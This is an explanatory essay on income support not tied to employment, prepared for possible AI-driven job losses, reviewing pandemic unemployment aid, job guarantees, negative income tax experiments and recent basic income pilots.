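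Public health insurance can cover people whether or not they have a job. Before 1995, Taiwan had separate schemes for private employees, government staff and farmers, which together covered less than 60 percent of the population. That year the government merged them into one national insurer, which covered more than 90 percent within months. People in Taiwan now keep their health insurance when they lose a job. Premiums still depend heavily on wages, although the government added a levy on dividends, interest and rent in 2013.

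In the United States, the difficult part of separating health insurance from employment would be paying for it. An employer pays roughly $8,000 a year toward a single worker's premium. If the government took over this insurance and raised taxes to fund it, workers would be worse off unless employers passed that $8,000 on as wages. Economists expect employers to do so in the long run, but there is no guarantee they would in the first year.

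### Unemployment pay without the usual record

The largest recent attempt to drop a work-record test was Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), an emergency program Congress created in March 2020. It covered people whom regular unemployment insurance leaves out, including the self-employed, gig workers and those with too short a work history. Applicants had to certify that a listed pandemic-related reason kept them from working. Weekly benefits were at least half the state's average unemployment benefit, and Congress added a supplement of $600 a week until the end of July 2020 and $300 a week for much of 2021.

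In August 2020, states reported nearly 15 million continuing claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, about half of the national total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that this count overstated the number of people because it included claims for past weeks. The program paid out about $130 billion before it expired in September 2021.

It was also slow, with states taking more than five weeks on average to send the first payment. Most state unemployment offices ran on old computer systems that took applicants' earnings from employers' quarterly reports, which don't cover the self-employed. The Internal Revenue Service, which already had most people's tax returns and bank details, sent pandemic relief payments to more than 80 million people within about three weeks of the same law's passage.

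The missing records also made fraud easy. Until the end of 2020, applicants did not need to document their past work, and criminals filed thousands of claims in stolen names. The Labor Department later estimated that 35.9 percent of PUA money was paid improperly, a figure that includes honest mistakes and missing paperwork. Across all pandemic unemployment programs, GAO estimated fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the money paid out.

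A work record shows the benefits office that an applicant exists, that they have paid in, and roughly what they used to earn. A government that stops using work records needs another way to check identity and income, such as a population register or tax returns, and has to set it up before a crisis.

PUA's effect on work is harder to isolate because the pandemic had closed so many businesses. About half the states ended the federal benefits early, in June and July 2021. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and their co-authors used unemployed people's bank records and found that, for every eight people who lost benefits, about one more had found a job by early August than would have otherwise. The benefits kept some people from working, but for most people who lost them, the cutoff only reduced their income.

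### Halfway measures: paying people to stay in work or return to it

Some policies leave benefits tied to employment and try to keep people in jobs. Wage insurance pays workers who take a lower-paid job part or all of the difference. The United States offered it for years to workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade and whose new job paid less than $50,000. It covered half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, enough for the program to pay for itself. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find another job.

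Short-time work protects the job itself. When a German firm's orders fall temporarily, it can cut hours instead of staff, and the federal employment agency replaces 60 percent of the lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. A childless worker who takes home €2,400 and goes down to half time loses €1,200 and gets €720 back, keeping 80 percent of the old income. Nearly 6 million Germans were on the scheme in April 2020. German unemployment rose by little more than one percentage point that year, while the American rate rose from 3.5 to 14.8 percent in two months. But the scheme is designed for temporary losses of work. If software has permanently replaced that work, the subsidy keeps people in jobs that are disappearing and delays their search for new ones.

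Tax incentives for retention reward employers who don't lay people off, but the government also pays for workers the firm would have kept anyway. The Paycheck Protection Program, which forgave loans to small American firms that kept their staff during the pandemic, had the same problem. David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the 2020 money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went mainly to owners, shareholders and creditors.

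In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a sequence of measures. He starts with better statistics on displacement, then recommends wage insurance, retention incentives, training grants and help with matching workers to employers, all to slow job losses while society adapts. He accepts that these would be costly and inefficient, but expects the productivity gains from AI to make up for it. If AI permanently lowers demand for labor, he thinks incentives will no longer be enough and a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support. He mentions universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and accounts that give everyone a stake in capital.

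His company, Anthropic, attached unemployment rates to the sequence in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the announcement that accompanied the essay. The announcement proposes wage insurance and retention incentives for a scenario of about 5 percent unemployment. At 10 percent, it prioritizes larger and broader unemployment insurance, along with basic-needs relief and incentives for firms to displace workers gradually. It reserves basic income, state investment funds and shared equity for "unprecedented" unemployment.

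The unemployment rate is a poor trigger on its own, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income, but it does not tie any policy to a particular level of them. A country that waited for 10 percent unemployment would also have to build a payment system during an emergency, as happened with PUA. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in policies that make rapid adoption tolerable, though it has also committed $200 million to research and trials of such policies.

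In January 2026, Amodei suggested that very rich companies might keep paying employees who no longer add economic value in the traditional sense (Fortune, 2026). That would help staff at the companies that prosper but leave out people those companies had never hired.

### Services instead of cash

Universal basic services would give everyone free or nearly free access to essentials. Researchers at University College London's Institute for Global Prosperity set out the idea in 2017. They proposed keeping Britain's existing health care and schooling and adding free bus travel, basic phone and internet access, meals for the households most short of food, and 1.5 million new rent-free homes. They put the cost at £42 billion a year, or 2.3 percent of national income. The package was small because the researchers assumed that most people would go on buying their own housing and food.

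Services can spend more on people with greater needs, as a health service does when someone falls ill, whereas a uniform cash payment gives everyone the same amount. A payment of $1,000 a month would be generous to a healthy 30-year-old but would cover little of a $100,000 cancer treatment. The government can also use its size to hold down prices, and landlords can't capture the value of a free bus pass by raising the rent. On the other hand, people can't exchange a service for something they need more, and they depend on the quality of the local school or clinic. Any list of services will also leave out things people need, such as shoes, furniture or a train ticket to a funeral.

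The two work best together. Public health care would have spared the laid-off woman a health premium that took more than a third of her unemployment pay. But with services alone, funding still depends on employment. Services also employ many people whose pay rises with wages elsewhere, so they may not become cheaper as fast as manufactured goods.

### The case for keeping the tie

Some people would rather guarantee jobs than income. An essay in Democracy Journal calls for a "people with purpose preference" in national policy, meaning that governments should steer AI toward uses that make workers more valuable. In The American Prospect, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes a tax on AI to fund public jobs. The tax rate would rise or fall until new jobs match those that AI eliminates. Both arguments are based on evidence that unemployment harms people, including their health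 and families, more than the loss of pay explains.

A job guarantee is a standing offer of paid work to anyone who qualifies. The best test in a rich country took place in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and repairs for the town. Everyone earned at least the collectively agreed minimum, about €1,500 a month. Residents could turn down a job and keep their unemployment benefits, but nobody did.

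Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the program in three ways. They sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They also compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns, and its participants with unemployed people in three of those towns. In February 2021, when only the early starters had jobs, their income averaged €1,280 a month, against €888 for the others. The early starters also scored higher on an index of what work provides, such as activity, recognition and relief from money worries (0.68 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). The program had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or physical health. The surveys covered only about 20 people in each group, but the main gains persisted a year later.

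Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 points, more than in any of 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but this result is less certain because around three in ten of those towns did better relative to their own benchmarks. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced ordinary ones or that newly unemployed people stopped looking for work to wait for a guaranteed job. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere, and most of the difference came from subsidized jobs. The program raised the authorities' spending per person by 28 percent, from €850 to €1,092 a month. Until the end of 2022, the extra cost was €388 a month, almost the same as participants' extra income of €390.

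These results favor a job guarantee over leaving people on unemployment benefits. They don't show that it is better than giving people the same money without the job, because participants gained income and work at the same time. They also don't show whether a program for 112 people in one town could be expanded to employ 30 percent of a national workforce. Machines could also take over much of the gardening and carpentry as they improve.

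The most careful argument about when support should depend on work comes from Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. They ask how a planner who wanted the greatest total well-being would divide up work as machines became better at it. The planner would let the least productive workers, and those who like their jobs least, stop first. American work requirements do roughly the reverse, since they apply to people with low incomes. Korinek and Juelfs find only two good reasons to push people into work. Someone's work may benefit others in ways that pay does not reflect, for example by keeping a community connected or politically stable. Or people may misjudge how much good a job does them. The best subsidy *s* for a person's work adds up the two:

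$$s = \frac{\bar{\alpha}\,\bar{x}'(\bar{a}) + \left[\alpha\, x'(a) - \hat{\alpha}\, x'(\hat{a})\right]}{u'(c)}$$

The first term in the numerator is what a little more of this person's work adds to benefits that everybody shares. The bracket is the true value of that work to the person, apart from pay, minus the value they believe it has. Dividing by *u′(c)*, the value to them of one more dollar, converts the sum into money. Suppose an extra hour is worth $2 to the community and $5 to the worker, who notices only $3 of it. The right subsidy is $4 an hour. If the worker judges the value correctly and nobody else benefits, the right subsidy is zero. If the job mainly adds to traffic jams or a race for status, the government should tax it.

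Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments could measure these quantities or that people would agree on them, and they think society could provide company and structure in cheaper ways than compulsory work. They note that unemployment makes people miserable while retirement on average makes them happier, because others regard retirement as earned and customs have grown up around it. They concede that similar customs for people without work might take a generation to develop, and that governments may need to support jobs for those who want them in the meantime. They favor a small basic income now rather than a large one, because help targeted at the poor still does more per dollar. They would link the payment to the part of national income that doesn't go to workers. If national income grew by half and the non-labor share rose from 40 to 60 percent, the payment would more than double.

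One objection to Korinek and Juelfs's argument is that their planner adds up well-being and gives no weight to the belief, common among voters, that people who can contribute should. Another is that, while the economy still needs human work, each person who stops working leaves fewer people to pay the taxes. Korinek and Juelfs reply that a person who quits once they have a basic income was working only out of need and is better off. That is true, but the remaining taxpayers have to make up the revenue, and the higher tax rates may discourage some of them from working too.

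Nobody turned down the jobs offered by the Austrian program in Gramatneusiedl, even though people could refuse without losing their benefits. If unemployed people underestimated the value of work, some of them should have refused. The problem in that town was a lack of job offers. A government could therefore fund jobs for people who want them and also support those who don't take one, as the Austrian program did.

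## The negative income tax and its experiments

A negative income tax (NIT) supports people without work while still letting them gain from taking a job. The tax office collects money from people above an income threshold and pays people below it, with payments that shrink as they earn more. Milton Friedman, on the right, and James Tobin, on the left, both supported the idea in the 1960s. President Nixon proposed a limited version, the Family Assistance Plan, which failed in the Senate. Between 1968 and 1982 the American and Canadian governments ran five large experiments, mainly to find out how much less people would work if they received such a payment.

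### The formula

An NIT has two settings. The guarantee *G* is the payment to someone who earns nothing, and the phase-out rate *t* is the share of each extra dollar of earnings that the government takes back. Someone who earns *E* receives

$$\text{payment} = G - tE$$

The payment reaches zero at the break-even income:

$$E^{*} = \frac{G}{t}$$

Suppose the guarantee is $15,000 a year and the phase-out rate is 50 percent. A person with no earnings receives $15,000. If they take a part-time job that pays $10,000, the payment falls to $10,000 and their total income is $20,000. The payment stops when earnings reach $30,000. The woman laid off at 40 would get $1,250 a month through the 21-year gap between her unemployment pay and her pension. That is only a quarter of her old wage, so an NIT would keep her out of the worst poverty but would not preserve her standard of living.

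A government could produce the same incomes by paying everyone a universal basic income (UBI) of $15,000 and taxing all earnings at 50 percent. In the table, the NIT also taxes earnings above the break-even income at 50 percent.

| Earnings | NIT payment (+) or tax (−) | Net income with the NIT | UBI | Tax at 50% | Net income with the UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
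| $10,000 | +$10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | +$5,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $90,000 | −$30,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |

The reward for working is also the same, since everyone keeps half of any extra dollar. The gross cost, which is everything the government pays out, is $75,000 for the UBI and $30,000 for the NIT. The net cost, which is the amount that moves from some people to others, is $30,000 in both cases, all of it from the person on $90,000 to the three lowest earners. The people who receive the other $45,000 of the UBI pay the same amount back in tax.

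In the United States, a UBI of $15,000 a year for each of about 270 million adults would have a gross cost of some $4 trillion a year, more than half of federal spending. That figure doesn't show who would gain or lose, because that depends on which taxes fund the payments. But the government would have to collect more than it would for a negative income tax, and if voters won't accept the higher tax rates, the two policies are no longer equivalent. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) cites a simulation for British Columbia in which a UBI cost more than twice as much as an income-tested payment that reduced poverty by the same amount.

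A UBI arrives every month whatever the recipient earns, and the tax office adjusts for earnings later. To pay an NIT on time, officials need to know what people are earning now. Most NIT plans also treat the family as a unit, so a wife's earnings reduce the payment to her husband and children, whereas a UBI normally goes to each person separately.

### Guarantee, phase-out rate and cost

Under the break-even formula, a negative income tax cannot combine a guarantee high enough to live on, a phase-out rate low enough to make work pay, and a small budget. With a guarantee of $15,000 and a phase-out rate of 25 percent, payments would continue up to an income of $60,000, about the median full-time wage. With a rate of 75 percent, they would stop at $20,000, which would cost less, but workers would keep only 25 cents of each extra dollar, or about 17 cents after payroll tax. If the government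 wanted both a 25 percent rate and a cutoff at $30,000, it could guarantee only $7,500.

There is a similar limit on the funding side. If a flat tax at rate *t* on everyone's income has to pay for the guarantee, and average income is *Ȳ*, then

$$G = t\,\bar{Y}$$

If taxable income averages $60,000 per adult, a guarantee of $15,000 requires a 25 percent tax, on top of the taxes that pay for everything else. If that average fell by a fifth, the same tax would fund a guarantee of only $12,000.

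*The Work Response*, Burtless's survey of the American experiments for a 1986 conference, reports two computer simulations of national plans. Both used behavior observed in Seattle and Denver, and both assumed that the NIT would replace cash welfare and food stamps for working-age couples and single mothers. The table gives the range of their results in 1985 dollars.

| Guarantee, % of poverty line | Phase-out rate | Families receiving payments | Extra cost per year | Change in hours, couples receiving payments | Change in hours, all couples |
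|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50% | 22–24% | $7–16 billion | −6.5 to −9.5% | −0.8 to −1.4% |
| 75 | 70% | 10–12% | from a saving of $5 billion to a cost of $5 billion | −8.0 to −15.8% | 0 to −0.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 43% | $56–61 billion | −9.8 to −10.0% | −3.4 to −3.5% |
| 100 | 70% | 19–20% | $15–26 billion | −10.7 to −20.6% | −0.9 to −1.5% |

The most expensive plan would have cost about 1.5 percent of national income and ended poverty among the families it covered. Raising its phase-out rate from 50 to 70 percent cuts the extra cost by more than half. Couples who still receive payments work less than they would at the 50 percent rate, because they keep less of what they earn. But the total hours of all couples fall by less, because far fewer couples have incomes low enough to qualify. A government would choose a low rate to encourage recipients to work, but might choose a high one to protect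 work across the whole economy.

### What the experiments found

In the four American experiments, researchers recruited mostly low-income families and randomly assigned them to one of several NIT plans or to a control group that had only existing benefits. The average plan had a guarantee near the poverty line, which was $6,191 for a family of four in 1977, and a phase-out rate of 50 percent, according to *The negative income tax* (1981). Most families could receive payments for three years. In Seattle and Denver, a quarter of the sample could receive them for five years, and a small group was promised twenty. The table shows changes in hours relative to the control group, from Burtless's survey.

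| Experiment | Families | Guarantee, % of poverty line | Phase-out rate | Husbands' hours | Wives' hours | Single mothers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | 50–125 | 30–70% | −1.2% | −24.6% | none enrolled |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | 50–100 | 30–70% | −2.8% | −27.9% | no estimate |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | 77 or 101 | 40 or 60% | −6.5% | +5.0% | −30.0% |
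| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 | 92–135 | 50 or 70%, or a rate that fell as income rose | −8.8% | −17.9% | −14.0% |
| Weighted average | | | | −7.0% | −17.0% | −17.0% |

For husbands, the 7 percent reduction was 119 hours a year, or about three weeks of full-time work. Wives worked 93 fewer hours and single mothers 133 fewer. The percentages for wives look large partly because many did little paid work. In New Jersey they averaged only about 230 hours a year, so a drop of 56 hours cut their hours by about a quarter. In Gary and Seattle–Denver, people who already had jobs mostly kept their usual weekly hours but worked less over the year because they spent longer between jobs.

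Economists separate two reasons for working less. People with more money can afford more free time (the income effect), and people who keep less of each dollar they earn gain less from an extra hour of work (the substitution effect). In the experiments, men worked about 1 percent fewer hours when their income from sources other than work rose 10 percent, and also about 1 percent fewer when their take-home wage fell 10 percent with income held constant. Both effects are roughly a third as large as economists had estimated from ordinary surveys.

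A three-year experiment is a poor guide to a permanent program. In Seattle and Denver, families with five years of payments cut their work hours more than families with three. At the peak, husbands in the five-year group worked 13 percent fewer hours, wives 27 percent fewer and single mothers 32 percent fewer. But a temporary plan can also exaggerate the response, because people who want time off have a reason to take it while the payments last. Burtless concluded that the three-year results understated the lasting effect of a modest NIT by no more than a third.

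The payments were expensive for what they achieved because recipients earned less. Couples in Seattle and Denver received about $2,700 a year more than similar couples in the control group but earned almost $1,800 less, so their income rose by only about $900. Taxpayers therefore spent about $3 to raise a poor couple's income by $1. This figure leaves out the value of the time the couples gained, which some of them spent with their children or looking for a better job. The cost was lower in the national simulations, which include single mothers. For plans with a guarantee at the poverty line, it was at most $1.89 per dollar of added income.

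### Misreported earnings, dropouts and two local recessions

Families on an NIT plan received more money if they reported lower earnings, while control families did not. Researchers therefore compared the earnings that families in Gary and Seattle–Denver reported with those their employers reported for unemployment insurance. In the employers' figures, the drop in earnings in Gary disappeared entirely, as did much of the drop in employment. In Seattle and Denver the drop in wives' earnings nearly disappeared, but the results for husbands and single mothers changed fairly little.

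Burtless argued that underreporting costs taxpayers as much as idleness does. The economist Orley Ashenfelter, commenting on Burtless's survey at the conference, replied that a real program would use government records, so it might lose little money to either problem. Burtless pointed out that those records could arrive as much as 18 months late. That was a good objection in 1986, but it is weaker now. British employers, for instance, report pay to the tax authority every payday, and Universal Credit payments are based on those reports, though self-employment income is still hard to check.

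Dropouts are another weakness of the experiments. About a fifth of the New Jersey sample and a tenth of the rural one left before the end, according to the counts in *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024). The original New Jersey analysts then used only the middle two years of data and only the 693 couples who had stayed married and answered nearly every interview, about half of those enrolled.

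Riddell and Riddell reanalyzed the data on couples and found that random assignment had failed in two cities. In Seattle, the entire control group entered in December 1970, but half of the NIT group entered between August and October 1971. By then Boeing's near collapse had pushed local unemployment to 14 percent, and men in the NIT group were earning far less than the controls before any payment arrived. In Gary, the steel industry collapsed during enrollment. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the payments from those of the layoffs in either city.

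Riddell and Riddell used every available couple from the Denver and New Jersey experiments. For Manitoba's Mincome experiment, they digitized paper files from Canada's national archives, which enlarged the sample of Winnipeg couples by 65 percent, to 821. Wives' hours fell by 21 percent in Denver, 26 percent in Winnipeg and 36 percent in New Jersey. Husbands' hours fell by 10 percent in Denver and 8 percent in Winnipeg, with no clear change in New Jersey. Advocates of basic income have often cited an older study that found almost no change in Manitoba, but Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce its sample or its results.

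The experiments therefore noticeably reduced work among couples, although the new figures still depend on hours that families reported themselves, so some of the drop may be misreporting. By contrast, an earlier paper, *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2024), found that some single mothers in Denver and Manitoba worked more under the NIT. Many of them could already claim welfare, which typically took back more of each dollar they earned than the NIT did.

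### Marriages in Seattle and Denver

The most politically damaging finding concerned couples breaking up rather than work. From 1977 onward, Lyle Groeneveld, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma reported that the NIT raised the breakup rate among white and black couples in the Seattle and Denver experiments. Senators used the finding in 1978 against President Carter's plan to extend cash aid to poor two-parent families. The researchers' final report put the increase at 40 to 60 percent.

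Oddly, the effect was largest in the least generous plans, where breakups rose by 82 percent among white couples with five years of payments. Those plans guaranteed a wife who left with two children $3,200 a year, the same as ordinary welfare already offered, while the couple gained money by staying together. The most generous plans, which did give her more money if she left, had much smaller effects.

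Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?*, noticed that the original team had pooled couples who received only the NIT with couples who also received job training. Among those who received only the NIT, breakups were 14 percent higher than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They put the lasting effect at 5 percent or less, because a temporary payment can speed up separations that would have happened anyway. Dropouts also distorted the comparison, since 20 percent of control couples left the experiment, against 12 percent of NIT couples. Wives on an NIT plan had good reason to stay in touch after separating because their payments usually went up. Control wives had no such reason, so researchers probably missed some of the control group's separations.

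The recent reanalysis by Riddell and Riddell nearly settles the question. They found a rise in breakups only in Seattle, where random assignment had failed. The difference was 1.5 percentage points in Denver, too small to distinguish from zero, and about zero in Winnipeg. Winnipeg couples on the NIT were also happier than the controls. Marital satisfaction was 12 points higher among wives and 7 points higher among husbands. In the control group, 57 percent of wives were satisfied with their husbands' help at home, and the share was about 15 points higher in the NIT group.

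### Dauphin, where everyone could apply

Unlike the American experiments, Mincome offered an NIT to every family in and around a small town, Dauphin, as well as to a random sample in Winnipeg. The Dauphin program ran for about three years in the mid-1970s. The guarantee was 60 percent of Canada's low-income line, and the phase-out rate was 50 percent. About a third of families had incomes low enough to qualify, though many were due only small payments. The federal and provincial governments lost interest, and the experiment ended without money for analysis or a final report.

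Decades later, *The Town with No Poverty* (Forget, 2011) used Manitoba's health insurance records to compare Dauphin's residents with similar people elsewhere in the province. Hospital admissions in Dauphin fell by 8.5 percent relative to the comparison group, especially for accidents, injuries and mental health, and more teenagers stayed on for the last year of school. Supporters of basic income took this to mean that lower health spending could offset part of its cost.

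Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of ‘The Town with No Poverty’*, plotted the gap in hospital use between Dauphin and the comparison group year by year. Dauphin's residents had used hospitals more in the early 1970s, but the gap was already closing before the first payment and kept closing for seven years after the last one. Once he allowed for this trend, hospital use in Dauphin was about 5 percent higher while the payments lasted. That need not mean worse health, since people with a secure income may find it easier to take time off for treatment. Birth weights, which do not depend on when people choose to seek treatment, did not change. In the version he published in 2022, Green doubts that such a short run of data can support any firm conclusion. The Dauphin data do not support the hope that an NIT would reduce hospital spending. Green did not reanalyse the schooling result, which also comes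 from one town.

Dauphin also provides the only evidence on how a negative income tax affects work in a place where everyone is eligible. Calnitsky and Latner (2014) found that labor market participation there fell by 11.3 percentage points, and they attribute nearly 30 percent of the fall to the community setting rather than to each family's own payment. People may find it easier to stop working when their neighbors have the same choice. If so, experiments on scattered families understate the response to a national program. However, Dauphin is a single town and was not chosen at random.

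### When jobs are scarce

All this evidence concerns labor supply, the hours people are willing to work. If AI greatly reduced demand for labor, there would be too few jobs for the people willing to work. Widerquist (2005) points out in *A Failure to Communicate* that the experiments could not measure how employers respond, and so could not show how employment would change across a whole labor market. A few hundred families scattered across a city are too few to change its wages or vacancies.

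Suppose a town has 100 workers and 100 jobs, and an NIT leads 7 people to stop working. Employers are short of staff, output falls, and wages probably rise. Now suppose the town has only 80 jobs for its 100 workers. If 7 people stop working or looking for work, employers can fill any vacancies from the unemployed, so employment stays at 80 and the number of unemployed falls from 20 to 13. Burtless noted in a footnote that unemployment among people outside the program might fall if they were competing with recipients for a limited number of jobs. In such an economy, the reduction in work that worried Congress in the 1970s could be a benefit, because jobs would go to those who most wanted them.

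The number of jobs is never quite fixed, though. If fewer people compete for work, employers have to pay more, and some will hire fewer people or automate sooner. The people who leave may also be nurses or electricians whom the unemployed can't replace. And if displacement is temporary, longer spells out of work would slow the recovery. The labor supply results from the 1970s therefore apply best to an economy that still needs most of its workers, and apply less as jobs become scarcer.

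Layoffs would raise the cost of the plan far more than a reduced willingness to work would. If 100 people each earn $20,000, the plan with a $15,000 guarantee and a 50 percent rate pays each of them $5,000, for a total of $500,000. If they all cut their hours by 7 percent, each payment rises by $700 and the total cost by 14 percent. If instead 30 of them lose their jobs, those 30 payments rise by $10,000 each and the total cost by 60 percent. Payments would rise without an official having to declare an emergency, which is an advantage over American unemployment insurance, but they would rise just as the wages that the government taxes were falling.

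A scarcity of jobs would also change the best phase-out rate. When few jobs exist, a high rate discourages little work and lets the government afford a larger guarantee. But a lasting decline in demand for labor might leave millions of people with a few hours of paid work a week, and a 70 percent rate would take most of what they earned. Riddell and Riddell suspect that such people are still the most likely to change how much they work, even though married women in general now respond much less to pay and benefits than they did in the 1970s. Under near-complete automation, almost nobody would have earnings to reduce the payment, so the phase-out rate would hardly matter and the government would pay out about as much under an NIT as under a UBI.

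## Basic income pilots and what they measured

The negative income tax experiments reduced each family's payment as its earnings rose. Most of the recent trials pay a fixed sum regardless of earnings, which brings them closer to a UBI. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 pilots that began in the United States between 2017 and 2025. These pilots allocated $481 million to about 41,000 people, and the average pilot paid $616 a month for a year and a half.

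A universal basic income (UBI) would go to everyone for life, and taxpayers would fund it. A pilot ends on a date that recipients know in advance. Its organizers choose whom to pay, usually people on low incomes, and donors or a one-off government grant fund the payments, so nobody pays higher taxes for them. Most pilots also add cash to people's existing benefits, whereas many UBI plans would replace some of those benefits. American organizers usually call their programs "guaranteed income" because the programs don't cover everyone.

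A pilot can still show how a few years of extra money affects a particular group, provided that researchers choose at random who gets it and then follow both the recipients and the people not chosen. Only 35 of the 122 American pilots did this and published the results.

### Texas and Illinois

The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study is the strongest American trial of large payments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, helped fund it after suggesting in 2016 that technology might one day make a basic income necessary. Two nonprofits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in counties around Dallas and Chicago, with household incomes up to three times the poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. Participants' household income had averaged $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40 percent.

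*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys and time diaries with the earnings that employers reported to the state. Response rates were 97 percent halfway through and 96 percent near the end, so dropouts matter much less here than in the 1970s experiments. Among people who received $1,000, labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the control group. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less.

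For every dollar OpenResearch paid, the household's other income was about 28 cents lower than it would have been without the payments. In the earlier Seattle and Denver experiments, couples lost about 67 cents of earnings per dollar of negative income tax. The difference is probably partly because the earlier plans cut benefits by much of any increase in earnings, while the OpenResearch payment stayed the same.

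Recipients used most of the time they gained for leisure, with no increase in childcare, exercise or study. They were more likely than the control group to have applied for a job recently, but sent fewer applications. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, and they could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents. These findings do not support the common argument for basic income that a financial cushion lets people hold out for a better job.

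Recipients spent almost all the money each month or used it to work less. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that more than half of the extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Recipients' sense of well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. Companion papers on the same trial found few effects on health.

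The payments therefore reduced work by a real but moderate amount. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that the loss of tax revenue was small enough for a dollar of public spending to provide roughly a dollar's worth of benefit. People benefited mainly from being able to buy more and having more choice about how to use their time.

### Germany

DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* describes a German trial that the research institute ran with the association Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income"), which raised money for it from about 140,000 private donors. More than two million people applied in 2020. The researchers chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. From 2021 to 2024, 107 of them received €1,200 a month, which raised their incomes by 46 to 110 percent. Another 1,580 formed the control group.

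Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, used social security records to compare the two groups. Employment was almost the same in both. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and about 3 percent moved from full-time to part-time work, but both differences could be due to chance. Recipients applied for about one job every six months, compared with 1.5 in the control group, and didn't change employers more often.

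The German and American trials may not conflict on work, although Germans appeared to keep working while Americans cut back. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues could rule out only employment changes of more than about five points in either direction, and the American drop of 4.1 points falls within that range. The reductions in hours are also nearly the same in the two trials.

The German and American pilots conflict on mental health. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of 0.31 standard deviations among German recipients, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about the 62nd percentile. The American researchers could rule out any gain larger than 0.03 standard deviations. German recipients also slept longer, saw friends for 1.3 more hours a week, saved about a third of the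 money and gave away 7 to 8 percent. Most of the improvement in their well-being remained 18 months after the last payment.

### Finland and Ireland

In 2017 and 2018 Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, chosen at random from recipients of the lowest unemployment benefit. The payment was about the same as the benefit it replaced, so people without work were no richer. But they could keep all of it if they found a job, and they no longer had to prove that they were looking for one.

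Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found that employment did not change measurably in the first year, although taking a job had become considerably more rewarding. Participation in employment services stayed high even though it was no longer compulsory. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but this may not be due to the basic income, because stricter rules for unemployed people came into force in January 2018 and affected the control group more. Recipients also rated their lives higher, at 7.3 out of 10 compared with 6.8, but fewer than a quarter of the people surveyed replied.

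Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, selected by lottery from about 8,200 eligible applicants. It began in 2022, and the government later extended it to February 2026. After a year, recipients were spending about eight more hours a week on their art than the control group. A cost-benefit analysis for the government estimated a return of €1.39 for each euro spent, but much of that return was a monetary value assigned to better well-being.

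In October 2025 the Irish government announced a permanent successor to its basic income pilot for artists, and the following February it said the new scheme would again pay 2,000 artists, in three-year rounds. Artists often have more work they want to do than anyone will pay for, so the pilot may be a poor guide to how a laid-off accountant would spend the time. It does show that some people use a basic income to do more of their chosen work.

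### Mothers and babies in four American cities

Baby's First Years tested whether money alone helps poor children develop. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, greater Omaha and Minneapolis–St. Paul. They randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. They first promised the money for 40 months and later extended it to 76.

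Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth*, found that over the first three years, mothers who received larger transfers spent more money on things for their children and more time on early learning activities. Fewer of them lived in poverty. Paid work and well-being did not clearly differ between the two groups of mothers.

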